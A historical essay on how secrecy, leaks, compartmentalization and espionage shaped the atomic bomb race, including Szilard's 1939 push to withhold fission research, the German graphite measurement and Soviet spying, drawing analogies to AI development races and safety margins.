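# How secrecy, leaks and sharing have changed the pace and risks of strategic technology races

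## What secrecy and leaks can change in a technology race

A technology race is a competition between states or companies to be the first to build something powerful. The best-documented example is the atomic bomb, which all five major powers of the Second World War tried to develop. Other races have involved missiles, biological weapons, stealth aircraft and artificial intelligence (AI). Competitors guard what they know, steal from one another, publish, help their allies and guess at what the other side is doing. These actions affect how soon the technology arrives and how carefully it is developed.

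*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that when states stockpile a familiar weapon, the main dangers are war and wasted money. In a race for a new technology, by contrast, the winner may gain a sudden jump in power, and the development work can itself cause a disaster, such as an outbreak of disease from a weapons laboratory. Competitors have a good deal of control over this risk because they can slow down and test. Whether they feel able to do so depends largely on how far ahead they think they are.

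### Leads and safety margins

A *lead* is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. A *safety margin* is the part of that lead the leader can spend on testing and precautions before the rival overtakes it.

Suppose a project has a working but poorly tested system, and its only rival needs twelve more months to build the same thing. The project could spend four months on extra testing and still be eight months ahead. If a leak saves the rival ten months, the lead falls to two months, and the rival would finish two months before the tests end. The leader could then cut the tests short, accept second place or try to reach an agreement with the rival.

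The figures are invented, but leaks on this timescale are plausible. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord guesses that key ideas would leak within two months to two years of each breakthrough, even from an AI project guarded as well as Los Alamos, the wartime American bomb laboratory. Key ideas leaked from the American and British bomb programmes in much the same way.

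The arithmetic also assumes that the leader knows how large its lead is. A leader that never discovers the leak will keep testing for four months and lose a race it thought it was winning. One that wrongly suspects a leak may drop its tests unnecessarily. Even a leader that knows it has twelve months may choose to use that time making the system more powerful instead of testing it.

### Hidden methods and hidden progress

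*Technique information* is knowledge of how something is built, such as a design, an industrial process or a method of training an AI system. *Capability information* is knowledge of how far a competitor has got, but not how it got there. Either kind can reach a rival through a *leak*, which is any spread of knowledge against the holder's wishes, whether by theft, indiscretion or inference. The holder can also publish the knowledge or hand it over, which is *deliberate sharing*.

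A project can hide its techniques, its capabilities, both or neither. Physicists in Paris and New York hid neither in the spring of 1939, when they were still publishing their methods and results on uranium. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, hid both. The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 revealed its success, but the United States kept withholding important parts of the technique. An AI company might instead publish its training methods but keep the strength of an unreleased model secret. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that this kind of hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its competitor can respond.

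In practice, rivals often learn both kinds of information at once. A spy who obtains a blueprint learns something about the progress of the people who drew it, and anyone who observes a successful test learns that at least one technique works.

### Four effects on a rival's programme

Knowledge about a competitor can affect whether a rival starts a programme, which route it takes, how much risk it accepts and how fast it goes.

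Joining a technology race is often a gamble on whether the technology is feasible. Before 1945, governments did not know whether a bomb would take years or decades, or even the order of magnitude of its cost. Ord compares their position to an auction in which every bidder pays but only a sufficient bid wins, because a government that committed too little would lose its money and get no weapon. He calls the fact that a bomb could be built "a single bit of information", but learning it removed much of the gamble. The Soviet Union enlarged its programme immediately after Hiroshima. Information about capabilities can also discourage racing, since a state that learns it is hopelessly behind may decide not to compete.

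The choice of route matters because a project that does not know which method will work must either gamble on one or pay for several. The Americans could afford several, and they developed two kinds of bomb and tried different ways of purifying uranium in parallel. A follower that learns which methods succeeded can spend its money on those, though they may not be the best. Every wartime team that tried to purify uranium with gas centrifuges, for example, abandoned them, but after the war small groups made them work at about fifty times the efficiency of the other methods.

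Beliefs about a rival also change how much danger a project will accept. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team's score is its capability minus the precautions it takes, and the highest score wins. A team that overestimates its competitor may therefore give up precautions it could have kept and still won. Learning that it is behind may persuade a competitor to drop out, which lowers the risk, or to gamble on catching up. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. However, they were individuals playing a simplified game, and governments have other ways to respond, including sabotage and diplomacy.

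Speed is the effect that historians most often put into numbers. Judging those numbers takes some knowledge of what building a bomb involves.

### The physics behind the nuclear cases

*Fission* is the splitting of an atomic nucleus into large pieces, which happens when a neutron strikes certain heavy atoms. Chemists in Germany discovered it in uranium in December 1938. Each split releases energy and, on average, about two and a half new neutrons. If at least one of these neutrons splits another nucleus, and so on, the result is a *chain reaction*. A reactor keeps the reaction steady, while a bomb lets it grow explosively. The *critical mass* is the smallest amount of material that can sustain the reaction.

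Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. The two forms are chemically identical, so separating them requires enormous plants. *Enriched uranium* has a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium.

A reactor can run on natural uranium if it has a *moderator*, a material such as graphite or heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) that slows neutrons down. Slow neutrons are more likely to cause further fissions. Some of the uranium-238 in the reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into the element *plutonium*, which also works in a bomb. Because plutonium is chemically different from uranium, extracting it is much easier than enriching uranium.

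The harder part of the plutonium route is the bomb. In a *gun design*, an explosive charge fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another to exceed the critical mass. Plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity, plutonium-240, which tends to start the chain reaction too early. A gun cannot bring the pieces together fast enough to prevent a fizzle. An *implosion design* solves this with carefully shaped explosives that squeeze a ball of plutonium inwards from all sides. The Hiroshima bomb was a gun design and the Nagasaki bomb an implosion design. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to make light nuclei fuse, which can release far more energy.

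The first fission tests of four nuclear powers took place on these dates:

- United States: 16 July 1945
- Soviet Union: 29 August 1949
- Britain: 1952
- China: 1964

In hindsight, the American lead over the Soviet Union in July 1945 was a little over four years. Such leads depend on much besides knowledge. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, yet Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union did.

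### Bottlenecks and tacit knowledge

A project's *bottleneck* is its slowest necessary step, and a leak shortens the project only if it shortens this step. Imagine a country that needs three years to produce plutonium and, working at the same time, two years to design a bomb. Stealing a finished design would not bring the first bomb any closer, because the country would still need three years to produce the plutonium. Stealing reactor plans that cut plutonium production by a year would bring the bomb a year closer. Both tasks would then take two years, so the country could finish even sooner only by shortening both.

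No single piece of information was "the" secret of the atomic bomb. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart lists nine of the discoveries that led to it. Scientists had published five by March 1939 and withheld the other four. Researchers in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union independently realized that a self-sustaining reactor was possible with a suitable moderator, which was one of the four withheld discoveries. Keeping it out of the journals therefore cannot have held those countries back for long.

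It is often hard to tell which step was the bottleneck, and spending is a poor measure of delay. About 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge, the site of the uranium enrichment plants, and only about 8 per cent to Los Alamos and other research, which might suggest that ideas were the easy part. The Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, offers some support for this. An American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons background to design a bomb from unclassified material, though a design on paper is some way from a weapon. Ord notes that first-rate scientists were scarce at any price, and doubts that the implosion bomb would have been ready in time without three particular experts.

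Stolen documents could not have conveyed everything those experts knew. *Tacit knowledge* is skill learned by practice, which MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) describe in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* as knowledge "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". They argue that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented.

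Before the Second World War, the Berkeley group that invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, published many papers about it. Builders elsewhere still often failed until they hired somebody who had trained at Berkeley, according to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge, meaning skill learned through practice, seldom stops a weapons programme but makes it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. This obstacle can shrink as manufacturers build the skill into equipment. For example, copying DNA in a test tube once depended on a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it.

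### Why estimates of time saved are weak evidence

A *counterfactual estimate* is a judgement of how long a project would have taken without the leak, the secret or the help. According to Ord, the usual estimate is that Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project saved one to two years. The historian David Holloway thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which implies that spying saved two to three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, though he grants that it spared them much uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which sets out both historians' views, treats Holloway's figure as a subjective guess but still finds it believable, because checking a design is easier than inventing one. These writers agree on most of the facts but disagree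 about how long the Soviet project would have taken without spying.

Nobody can isolate the effect of knowledge on the wartime race for the atomic bomb, because there were few programmes and they differed in many other ways. Five powers tried to build a bomb, and only one succeeded before the war ended. They differed in money, uranium, industry and scientific talent, and the German invasion made the Soviet programme a much lower priority for its government.

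Many of the witnesses also had a reputation to protect. The Soviet authorities maintained that their scientists had received no help from intelligence. Russia's foreign intelligence service later admitted the help but credited the physicists with most of the work, according to The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*. The retired spymaster Pavel Sudoplatov claimed in his memoirs that Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and other famous physicists had knowingly passed on secrets. Critics found enough errors in his account to make "a troubling case" against it, according to Time's *Did Oppenheimer Really Help Moscow*. In *The Khariton version*, Smirnov and Yuli Khariton, who had helped design the first Soviet bomb, rejected the claim that intelligence deserved the credit for it.

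Documents could settle some of this, but Khariton and Smirnov note that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, kept no historical record of its project. Many of the existing papers stayed in closed archives until the Soviet Union collapsed, and those archives have only partly opened.

The effect of a leak is harder to measure when several happen at once. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that left out certain details. Soviet engineers used it as a general guide and filled some of the gaps with material from spies. Suppose that either source alone would have saved them a year, and that the two together also saved a year. Removing only one source would not have delayed them, so by this measure neither leak had any effect, even though together they saved a year. A historian who credits each with a year makes the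 opposite mistake and counts the same year twice.

An estimate of the time saved by a leak is more credible when it specifies which step the leak shortened. The historian Richard Rhodes, whose figure of two years Ord cites, bases it mainly on one event: the Soviet Union learned in March 1943 that plutonium could be used to make a bomb, when it might otherwise have had to wait until August 1945. Learning this twenty-nine months earlier would have brought the bomb forward by a similar amount only if nothing else was holding the project back in the meantime, and a shortage of uranium probably was. The head of the Soviet programme believed that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward the start of his first plutonium reactor by about a year.

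## Withholding research: what it denied rivals and what it cost

In early 1939, before any government had a bomb programme, Leo Szilard began the first organized attempt to slow a rival's atomic bomb by withholding research. Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany in 1933 and had worried about nuclear chain reactions ever since. In 1934 he applied for a British patent on the idea, and he later assigned it to the Admiralty because Britain kept a patent secret only if the government owned it. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that researchers share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists found scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and with the elements he then had in mind they were right.

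### The attempt to stop publication in 1939

Szilard was in the United States when he heard in January 1939 that fission had been discovered. Uranium was the element he had been looking for, and he guessed at once that its nucleus would release neutrons when it split. He wanted to keep this idea from Germany. The two people most likely to test it were Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University in New York, and Frédéric Joliot in Paris.

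Fermi's first response was "Nuts!". Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and put the chance at 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Fermi and Szilard both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard wanted to assume the worst and take precautions.

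On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that he would send a cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Weart, drawing on letters and cables, found that this made little impression because Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later about his own work on fission without mentioning secrecy, and weeks passed without a cable. Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

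Szilard and Walter Zinn had seen the same neutrons at Columbia on 3 March, and Fermi's group found them too. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, argued for withholding the papers. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view, and the journal agreed to delay publication.

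When news of the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. He also expected Joliot to stop publishing if the Americans stayed silent, because they could read his results without revealing theirs.

On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled a detailed proposal to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but would delay printing. Manuscripts would otherwise go only to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark.

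Support came quickly. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft agreed to help. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that a bomb was practical or that the secret could be kept. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold its future papers. The organizers also brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States, but they still needed the physicists in Paris to agree.

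Joliot's team replied in early April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons seen at the Carnegie Institution. Szilard explained that these neutrons were a different, harmless kind that appears some seconds after fission, and asked again. Joliot cabled back, "question studied my opinion is to publish now".

He had several reasons. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, which physicists then imagined would contain tons of natural uranium. He needed credit for his discoveries to raise money for power research. He also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany, and he doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact when he knew of only two backers, both refugees.

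The French turned down an agreement with Columbia partly because they believed that laboratories everywhere were rushing to make the same measurement. According to Weart, only Columbia was, so the agreement would have covered everyone then doing the experiment.

Their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission appeared in *Nature* on 22 April. Columbia also published. George Pegram, the head of the physics department, made that decision, and Szilard says that it rested partly on a misunderstanding. Szilard had told Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, about the Columbia results in confidence. When Rabi found that Goldhaber knew them, he concluded that they were no longer secret.

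The French figure convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and start experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. The paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences. These responses are good evidence that one publication helped start rival programmes. It is much less clear how long withholding the paper would have delayed them, because fission was public knowledge and other well-equipped laboratories could have counted the neutrons.

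### How censorship took hold in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States and the Soviet Union continued. President Roosevelt had appointed a uranium committee after Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to write to him, but in April 1940 the US government still left censorship to the physicists.

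Szilard began by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it yet. The paper was also a way to pressure the government. In a letter that a go-between forwarded to the White House, Einstein warned that the paper would appear unless somebody stopped it.

Szilard then persuaded others one at a time. Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, held back his thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep graphite's neutron absorption secret, but Pegram took Szilard's side. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a fissionable element, now called plutonium.

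This method failed when an author did not realize a result was sensitive. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made element 93 by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Element 93 decays into plutonium, but the two had not connected their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him every paper related to fission before they printed it. His committee would clear harmless papers for publication and circulate sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. It would publish the sensitive papers later, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the system covered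 all American fission research.

Under Breit's plan, editors sent every paper to people who would recognize the danger, so the plan did not depend on each author to do so. It also came at a better time, when the German army was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. Physicists ran the scheme without government involvement.

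### What had already escaped

Besides the discoveries already in print by March 1939, the open literature contained at least one useful method. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist working in Britain, had wondered whether to publish his paper on how to calculate a critical mass, but he did. In 1940 he and Otto Frisch used the same approach to show that a bomb needed kilograms of highly enriched uranium, not tons, and reported this in a secret memorandum to the British government.

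In Leningrad, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton had read the published paper. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), they used it to calculate a critical mass of 10 kilograms, and their own paper went unpublished only because Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Britain had therefore published the means of calculating the critical mass before it hid the result. The Soviet Union gained little at the time, since the invasion stopped almost all of this work.

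The idea behind plutonium was also hard to contain. In July 1940 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker wrote a secret report on obtaining energy from uranium-238 by way of element 93, possibly without having seen the Berkeley letter. A 1941 German report by Fritz Houtermans dealt with element 94, which is plutonium. Weart thinks Turner's paper could have been an essential clue for Germany, but withholding it can have delayed Germany by a few months at most on the basic idea, although neither report gave Germany any plutonium.

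### The graphite secret

The best-known argument for the secrecy of 1940 concerns the measurement that made Fermi lose his temper. Graphite works as a moderator only if it absorbs very few neutrons. Physicists measure this absorption in millibarns as a *cross-section*, the effective target area that each nucleus presents to a neutron. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi obtained 3.0 millibarns for carbon, low enough to be promising.

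In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme then relied on heavy water, of which it never had enough. In the traditional account, Bothe made a mistake that Fermi's figure would have exposed. Weart suggests that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading theorist, said in 1967 that Bothe had overlooked the air between his graphite blocks. Other accounts attribute the error to traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly.

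Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the wartime reports and recalculated the results. Bothe had placed a neutron source inside a sphere of graphite bricks made by Siemens and measured how far the neutrons spread before the graphite absorbed them. He converted that distance, *L*, into an absorption cross-section with the formula

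σ(absorption) = 1 / (3 × N² × σ(scattering) × L²)

where *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume and σ(scattering) expresses how readily carbon deflects neutrons. Bothe and Fermi both used a scattering value of about 4 barns, when the correct value is about 4.9. Because this number is in the denominator, both sides' absorption figures came out roughly 20 per cent too high.

The table gives the original and corrected figures from Park and colleagues. The last column shows the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons as all the impurities combined.

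| Material | Wartime absorption (millibarns) | Corrected absorption (millibarns) | Boron equivalent (parts per million by mass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite (Germany) | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX graphite (United States) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer graphite (United States) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT graphite (United States) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 7.5 (Bothe), 4.9 (Manhattan Project) | 3.2 | none |

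An independent measurement supports the corrected German figure. A few months after Bothe's experiment, Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found about seven boron atoms per million and a trace of cadmium in Siemens graphite. When Park and colleagues simulated carbon with those impurities, they also got 7.7 millibarns. The agreement makes Heisenberg's explanation very unlikely, because even 1 per cent of air would have raised the figure to 17.7 millibarns.

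Bothe measured his graphite correctly, apart from the scattering value that everybody used, but he wrongly attributed most of the absorption to the carbon. He had burned some graphite and tested the ash for impurities, not knowing that much of the boron escapes during burning. Fermi did the same test in the same month and found less than half the absorption he expected. Szilard suspected that boron had escaped as vapour, but a physicist at National Carbon, which had measured the boron in this graphite for him, replied that any such loss would be small.

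Bothe's practical conclusion was also reasonable. Karl-Heinz Höcker, another member of the German programme, had calculated that a chain reaction was impossible if the moderator's neutron absorption cross-section exceeded 7.8 millibarns. Siemens graphite, at 7.7, was barely inside the limit. In 1980 a former student of Bothe's showed that a reactor built with it would have had to be so much larger than the first American one that it would have been impractical.

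The Americans solved the problem by finding a better raw material. Manufacturers make graphite by heating coke, and the purest coke is a by-product of oil refining. In the winter of 1941–42 their physicists visited the Speer company in Pennsylvania, which was using an unusually pure petroleum coke from the nearby Kendall refinery. This coke lowered absorption by 1.0 millibarn compared with AGX graphite. Heating the graphite to about 3,000°C, which drives out many impurities but not boron, lowered it by another 0.4. Fermi used the resulting AGOT graphite to complete the first working reactor on 2 December 1942.

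Siemens used imported American petroleum coke until January 1940 and later used various cokes made from coal. The German steel industry was also short of coke. When the German army reviewed the uranium project in February 1942, it knew that Bothe's graphite had contained boron but judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce. The army handed the project to a civilian ministry because it did not expect the work to decide the war.

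On this evidence, the Germans' bottleneck was the supply of low-boron carbon, which Fermi's measurement could not have provided. Publishing it might still have changed what they looked for. Heisenberg had predicted in 1939 that carbon's absorption cross section would be 3 millibarns, and a matching American measurement would have given Bothe a strong reason to suspect impurities in his graphite rather than a problem with carbon in general. Such confidence mattered in the United States, where suppliers also told Szilard that removing boron was not worth the effort, but the physicists kept looking for purer graphite for another year.

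However, a German search for purer graphite would have started from a worse position. By March 1942 Hanle had found a sugar with almost no boron, but he proposed it as a reference sample, not as a source of graphite by the ton. The chlorine treatment that removes boron dates from 1947. Records of what Siemens used are scarce. One of its managers claimed in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, but Park and colleagues suspect he meant graphite heated to a higher temperature, which would still have contained the boron. The secret probably denied Germany a useful clue, but Germany probably would not have built a reactor even with it.

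Fermi's low value for commercial graphite was also a less reliable clue than it looked. Park and colleagues think errors in his experiment caused it, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. The secrecy affected friendly countries too. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 favoured heavy water, and the British followed them in considering carbon an unlikely choice.

### What Flerov inferred from silence

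Withholding papers can hide a technique but still reveal that somebody is working on it. In 1940 two physicists in Leningrad, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without a neutron striking them. The *Physical Review* printed their short report on this *spontaneous fission* that summer. American laboratories would normally have hurried to check such a result, but no American response appeared.

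Early in 1942 Flerov, by then in the Soviet air force, looked through foreign physics journals in a university library in Voronezh. He found no response to his discovery and noticed that the leading American fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the work had become secret, and that spring he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet uranium project.

Stalin's government had much better evidence that a bomb was possible than this letter, which popular accounts sometimes credit with starting the Soviet bomb programme. The timing fits those accounts, since Stalin signed a directive on 28 September 1942 to investigate whether a uranium bomb was possible. But in October 1941 a Soviet agent had already passed on the report of Britain's MAUD committee, which found that a bomb was feasible with about twenty-five pounds of highly enriched uranium and proposed a way to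 produce it. The government did not act on the report, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the intelligence services, suspected a trap.

Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the change came after Stalin received separate information about German work on a bomb, and that the physicist Abram Ioffe drafted the directive. Flerov's letter may have added to the pressure, but it was probably a minor influence. In it, Flerov inferred that a secret project existed, whereas the MAUD report also explained what such a project would need to do. Even after the directive, the Soviet project grew slowly until Hiroshima.

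Flerov could draw his conclusion because well-known people had abruptly stopped publishing on a busy subject. A sudden restriction can be just as revealing inside a secret project. In July 1945 nobody told the scientists in Chicago when the first bomb test would take place, but Szilard worked out that it was close when the army stopped them from telephoning Los Alamos.

### Compartments inside the American project

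*Compartmentalization* means giving people only the information they need for their task. It limits what any one spy or careless talker can pass on, but it also stops colleagues from combining what they know. In June 1940 the American uranium committee came under a new defence research body that applied this rule strictly.

Szilard believed that the rule delayed the decision to build a bomb. At Columbia, he and Fermi were working on a chain reaction while the chemist Harold Urey studied how to separate uranium-235. Urey had orders not to discuss with them whether anyone could produce substantial amounts of it. As a result, Szilard wrote, no physicist in the country could tell the government that a plant could make enough uranium-235 for a bomb. Both projects stayed at low priority until British scientists, who had no such restrictions, pointed this out in 1941.

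If this is right, the United States lost time because of a rule meant to protect its lead, and another country made up for it by deliberately sharing what it knew. Szilard did not estimate the delay, and compartmentalization was only one cause of it. Earlier, an advisory group had been dissolved in June 1940, and six months of inactivity followed. The group's chairman feared that Congress would object to spending money on the advice of people who were not long-standing American citizens, including Fermi and Szilard.

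Szilard also had a grievance that could have biased his account. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a profile from the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, describes him as a frustrated outsider for much of the war and an outspoken opponent of the army's compartmentalization. General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, regarded him as a troublemaker at best and possibly an enemy agent.

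Szilard's wartime papers give a more mixed picture than his later recollections. In a March 1944 memorandum to Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago work, Szilard (1944) complained that it was almost impossible to investigate questions that would matter for future decisions. He had asked for tests of whether lead and bismuth could safely touch beryllium in a reactor's cooling system, but a colleague had refused because his orders were to concentrate on water cooling. The obstacle in this case was the project's priorities, not secrecy. Secrecy does come up in a draft letter of January 1942, where Szilard noted that neither he nor Fermi had clearance for all the uranium work, although Compton and Urey had repeatedly tried to change this.

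Germany restricted information in a similar way. Its Army Ordnance Office collected the scientists' reports and distributed them to those it thought needed them. Bothe apparently never learned directly that Hanle had found boron in the graphite he had tested, although comparing the two results would have explained most of the absorption that puzzled him.

### Wartime secrecy orders on patents

The harm from secrecy is easier to measure when it affects thousands of inventions. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studied an American law of July 1940 that allowed the Patent Office to order that inventions be kept secret. Examiners forwarded applications that seemed relevant to defence, and staff from the military and other agencies reviewed them. An applicant who received an order got no patent for the time being, could not disclose the invention and had no right of appeal.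 Later amendments added penalties of up to two years in prison.

During the war, the office issued more than 11,000 orders, covering about one in twenty-five applications, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The government lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. Most of the exceptions concerned nuclear energy, and Gross left the Manhattan Project's patents out of the analysis.

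Gross compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical field, and checked whether the difference between them changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. When the orders ended, an invention filed in 1940 might have been secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. This was a fairer test than simply comparing secret and ordinary patents, because the reviewers chose important inventions, which later patents tend to cite more often anyway.

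Secrecy seems to have reduced follow-up inventions based on the patents of inventors without government research contracts. Their secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. Patents that officials had reviewed but not made secret showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference. The patents of government contractors, who could ask permission to share inventions with military suppliers, did not show it either. The effect appeared mainly in follow-up patents filed three or four years after the original invention and then faded, so secrecy does not seem to have suppressed the original ideas permanently.

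Secrecy orders also changed what companies worked on. Firms that received many orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this lasted until at least 1960. The effect was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. Some may have switched to trade secrets instead of doing less research, but Gross argues that if that explained the decline, large firms would have reacted most. Sales also suffered, at least for a time. New chemical terms from secret patents were almost entirely missing from Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but the gap had closed by 1949.

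Gross tested whether the orders kept inventions hidden by tracking how often about 1,100 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war were used in other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from other patents, but their use rose sharply when the orders ended. That is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print. It doesn't show whether Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had stolen the inventions or developed them independently, so the evidence that secrecy harmed American inventors is stronger than the evidence that it harmed rivals.

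## Stolen designs and the Soviet atomic bomb

Historians know much more about what the Soviet Union learned from atomic spies than about what any rival learned from secret patents. Russian archives have released some of the stolen papers and Soviet physicists' assessments of them. One of the stolen papers, Britain's MAUD report of 1941, allows an unusual comparison because the American government received it from its authors about three months before the Soviet government got it from a spy.

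### The MAUD report in Washington and Moscow

The MAUD Committee (1941) wanted Britain to start work on a bomb and to collaborate with American scientists. In July 1941 a draft of its report reached Vannevar Bush, who ran American defence research, and his colleague James Conant. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, the draft predicted a bomb in about two years. The draft recommended separating uranium-235 by gaseous diffusion, which means pumping uranium as a gas through very fine barriers.

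Even information that was shared willingly did not always reach the people who could use it. The British had also sent their minutes and reports to Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American uranium committee, and heard almost nothing back. When the physicist Mark Oliphant visited Briggs in Washington, he found that "this inarticulate and unimpressive man had put the reports in his safe" (quoted in Ptak, 2008). Oliphant then took the British case to Conant, Lawrence and Fermi.

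Meanwhile, Bush asked a National Academy of Sciences panel under Arthur Compton to check the British figures. He briefed President Roosevelt in October, and Roosevelt told him to explore the idea. The panel agreed with the British that a bomb was feasible. Bush sent its report to Roosevelt on 27 November, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014) records, and the president replied in January 1942.

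Moscow had the same conclusions by then. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes a message from the Soviet intelligence station in London about a meeting on 16 September 1941, where British officials heard that a bomb could be ready in two years. The MAUD report itself followed in October. Shamberg names the diplomat Donald Maclean as the source of the September message, while Holloway says that another British official, John Cairncross, passed on the report. Both men belonged to the Cambridge Five, Britons who spied for the Soviet Union.

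With the German army near Moscow, the Soviet government set the report aside, and Beria suspected a trap. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, quotes an intelligence officer who said Beria thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work with no future. Shamberg attributes the same suspicion to Stalin.

Physicists could have tested this suspicion. Bush had put the same question to experts within weeks, but in the Soviet Union nobody showed the report to Igor Kurchatov, who became the project's scientific director, until October or November 1942. He saw at once that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

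The lost year probably made little difference to the laboratory work, because the project stayed tiny even after Stalin approved it. Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees in April 1944, only 25 of them scientists. But Holloway thinks espionage would have helped the Soviet Union more if its leaders had paid more attention during the war. The clearest opportunity they missed was to look for uranium. Their only wartime mining effort, in Tajikistan, aimed for four tons of uranium salts a year.

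### What the spies passed on

Spies delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, according to research on Soviet intelligence files cited in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. The two most important sources were physicists at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German Communist who had fled to Britain, came with the British team. Theodore Hall was nineteen when he offered his help to a Soviet representative in New York. Both gave the Soviet Union information on uranium enrichment, and two spies separately gave it the design of the implosion bomb.

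Other people supplied smaller pieces:

- Russell McNutt passed on plans of a plant at Oak Ridge.
- Alan Nunn May provided data on a Canadian reactor and 162 micrograms of uranium-235.
- David Greenglass handed over a part from a plutonium bomb.
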